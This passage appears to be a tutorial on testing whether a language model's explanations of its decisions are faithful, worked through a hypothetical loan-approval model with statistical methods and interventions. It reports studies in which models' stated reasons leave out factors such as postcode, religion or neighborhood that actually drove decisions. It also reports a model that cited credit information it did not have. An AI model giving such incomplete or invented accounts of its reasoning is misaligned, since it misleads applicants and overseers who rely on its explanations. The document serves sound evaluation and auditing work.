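This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If the tester had built five pairs from each of 100 applications, the results within each group of five would probably be correlated. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) adjusts for this by multiplying the required sample size by

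1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the average group size and ρ the correlation within groups. With *m* = 5 and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 1.8. The 500 pairs would be worth about 278 independent ones, and the interval would run from about 4 to 14 points.

The tester also gives the predictor explanations from another model that made the same decisions. Accuracy with these is 76 percent. In 40 pairs, only the loan model's own explanation leads to the right prediction, and in 15, only the other model's does. The loan model's explanations therefore have an advantage of 5 points, with an interval of 2 to 8, so they contain some information specific to that model. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an advantage of only one point, like the one in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the tester would need about 7,000 pairs if just one of the two explanations led to the right prediction in 9 percent of them.

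### Unstable decisions or a bad explanation

The predictor is still wrong on 95 pairs. Because the model gives its usual decision 97 percent of the time, even a perfect predictor would be wrong on roughly 15 of the 500. The other 80 or so errors must have another cause, such as an incomplete account of the rule or a predictor that misunderstood it.

If the model had given its usual decision only 82 percent of the time, nearly all the errors could have come from instability. To explain its decision accurately, the model would then have to say that it could have decided differently, but *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that models never expressed such uncertainty.

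To find out what the explanation is missing, the tester groups the pairs by which details differ. In the 100 pairs with different postcodes, the explanation corrects 4 predictions and spoils 16. In the other 400, it corrects 71 and spoils 14. If the explanation made no difference on average in the first group, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 16 would occur about 1.2 percent of the time. But the tester has checked five details, and a common adjustment for multiple checks requires a probability below 1 percent. The postcode may well be what the explanation is missing, but the tester needs new data to confirm this.

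Small groups also need an exact calculation. Suppose an explanation corrects 4 predictions out of 50 and spoils none. This could easily be chance, since four coin flips all land the same way one time in eight. Yet the usual formula gives an interval of 0.5 to 15.5 points for the gain, which excludes zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against intervals like this one, which are based on the central limit theorem, when there are fewer than a few hundred data points.

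### Changing the postcode

The tester takes 400 new applications and submits each with two postcodes, one in Eastside and one in Westside, areas with similar average incomes. Nothing else in the application changes. The model declines 51 applications only with the Eastside postcode and 11 only with the Westside one. An Eastside postcode therefore raises the decline rate by 10 points, with an interval of 6 to 14. Random variation could change up to about 23 of the 400 decisions, but those changes should be split about equally between the two directions.

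The tester runs both versions of those 62 applications ten more times to find out which decisions the postcode really changed. The difference persists in 40. The explanations mention location in only 2 of those 40, so they fit the decisions but leave out an important part of the rule. With counts this small, the tester should read the explanations rather than rely on an automatic judge. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic judge to detect such mentions, and it agreed with people 84 percent of the time.

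Their study found similar omissions in real models. Across 2,500 invented loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than the same applicants with a majority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision changed. In one case, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version of the application and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

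The stated reasons can also change when the decision doesn't. Agarwal and colleagues presented each mortgage application in two versions, one with details of a neighborhood with a large minority population and one with details of a mostly white neighborhood. Mistral-7B declined both versions at nearly the same rate. But when it declined both versions of an application that paired a majority-Hispanic neighborhood in New York with a white one, it gave "other" as a reason 51.3 percent of the time for the Hispanic neighborhood and 7.7 percent of the time for the white one. The study covered only small models, and the applications lacked details such as credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighborhood.

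The loan tester now asks the model for a fuller account of the 40 decisions and explains that it is for an internal audit. In 33 cases, the account describes a rule of declining applications when debt payments exceed 40 percent of income, or 35 percent in Eastside, and attributes the lower limit to more expected defaults there. As a control, the tester also asks whether the application's reference number mattered, and the answer is yes in only one case.

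The tester then tries this rule on 500 new pairs. The rule corrects 22 percent of the predictions and turns 3 percent from right to wrong, a net gain of 19 points (interval 15 to 23). Accuracy is now 91 percent, close to the 97 percent that a perfect predictor could reach. The new explanation describes the decision rule well for applications like these. All three conditions held from the start, and the model could state the rule but usually didn't.

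### Testing the steps

Before each decision, the model writes out the debt ratio and a limit and compares them. The tester takes 100 declined applications and lowers the written ratio by 10 points, which brings it under the limit. The model then approves 83 of them. When the tester only rewords the sentence, 4 decisions change. The decisions therefore depend on this written step, although the model also declines 71 of the applications when it decides without writing anything.

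If the tester keeps the written ratio and limit but changes the postcode, only 3 decisions change. The postcode seems to affect decisions mainly by changing the limit the model writes.

The tester also checks whether the model works out the ratio internally when it decides without writing out its reasoning. The tester copies activations that might hold the ratio from an approved application into a declined one. The decision changes in 48 of 200 attempts, compared with 38 of 200 when the tester copies activations from a random part of the network. The difference is 5 percentage points, with an interval of −3 to 13, so this claim is undecided.

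A finer measure could detect effects too small to change the decision. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) studies mortgage decisions using the difference between the model's scores for "approve" and "deny". If a swap reduces this margin from 2.0 to 0.4, the probability of approval falls from 88 to 60 percent. Approval is still more likely than denial, so a test that counts only changed decisions would miss the effect.

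### From results to a verdict

The tester should decide in advance what the smallest useful gain would be. If that is 3 points, an interval of −2 to 2 is good evidence that the explanation doesn't help enough, while an interval of −2 to 9 is inconclusive.

| Results | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The explanation supports the original answer, but any gain on related cases is too small to be useful | Fits the answer only |
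| It improves predictions more than the controls do, and it names the causes that experiments find | Describes the decision rule |
| Changing the steps it reports in the written reasoning changes the answer as expected, and harmless edits don't | Describes written steps that the answer depends on |
| Swapping the internal values it describes gives the predicted answers on new cases, and control swaps don't | Matches the internal computation |
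| The intervals are too wide, or the controls work as well as the real test | Undecided |

An explanation can meet the standard for one verdict but not for the higher ones. The loan model's first explanation correctly reported the debt ratio, which was a written step, but the rule it gave was incomplete because it left out the postcode.

When a check fails, the result usually suggests which condition to examine next.

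| Failed check | Likely cause | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| The answer changes between runs | Simulability, unless the odds are stable | Run it more often and ask for an explanation that includes the odds |
| The answer changes with the wording | Simulability | Fix the wording, or test each wording separately |
| The explanation doesn't support the answer | Approximability | Check the software that reads the answers, then ask about missing assumptions |
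| Answers are stable, but the explanation doesn't improve predictions | Approximability if someone else can find a short rule that does; otherwise, probably no such rule exists | Give another model 50 decisions and ask for a rule, or cover a narrower range of cases |
| The explanation omits a measured cause | Approximability, or none of the three if the model names the cause when asked differently | Change who is asking and why, and include a false cause as a control |
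| Changing the written steps has no effect | Possibly none, since the model may not need the text | Test the text as if the model had written it after the answer |
| Swapping internal values doesn't give the predicted answers | Approximability, or the tester swapped the wrong part | Try other parts and a rival procedure |

### Which verdict is enough

To predict the model's decisions, the lender needs an explanation that describes the decision rule for the kind of applications the lender receives. The first explanation might be good enough for comparing applicants within Eastside, but not for comparing applicants from different areas.

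An engineer repairing the model may only need to know that the postcode matters to justify removing it from the applications, although other details could still reveal where someone lives. To retrain the model to write the same limit for everyone, the engineer needs to know that the limit is the step that changes. To edit the network itself, the engineer needs evidence about its internal computation.

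The engineer should then repeat the tests on both decisions and explanations, because a repair that improves one can make the other worse. When Agarwal and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to ignore neighborhoods, the average gap in denial rates fell from 12.0 to 5.6 points. But the model began to cite credit history more often for minority neighborhoods in 10 of the 15 combinations of state and ethnic group, although it still had no information about anyone's credit.

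People affected by a decision need its actual reasons. In the United States, *Comment for 1002.9*, an official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, requires lenders' stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. An explanation that merely fits the decision is therefore not enough, but lenders don't have to describe the model's activations.

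European law can require more detail. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarizes a case in which a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the explanation must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data mattered and how. It may be appropriate to tell them how different data would have changed the result, but just giving them an algorithm is not enough.

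Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that researchers should also judge explanations by whether people can act on them. They propose experiments that measure whether explanations lead to better decisions, but haven't run any themselves. An explanation can be faithful but too technical to help anyone. But they add that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", so usefulness can't replace faithfulness.

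After reading that her debts are too high, the loan applicant might cut her payments from $1,900 to $1,800 a month, or 36 percent of her income. The model would probably decline her again because the limit in Eastside is 35 percent. If the explanation gave the full rule, she would know to cut her payments to $1,750. She would also know that the model would probably have approved her original application if she had lived in Westside, so she could challenge the rule even though she can't easily move.
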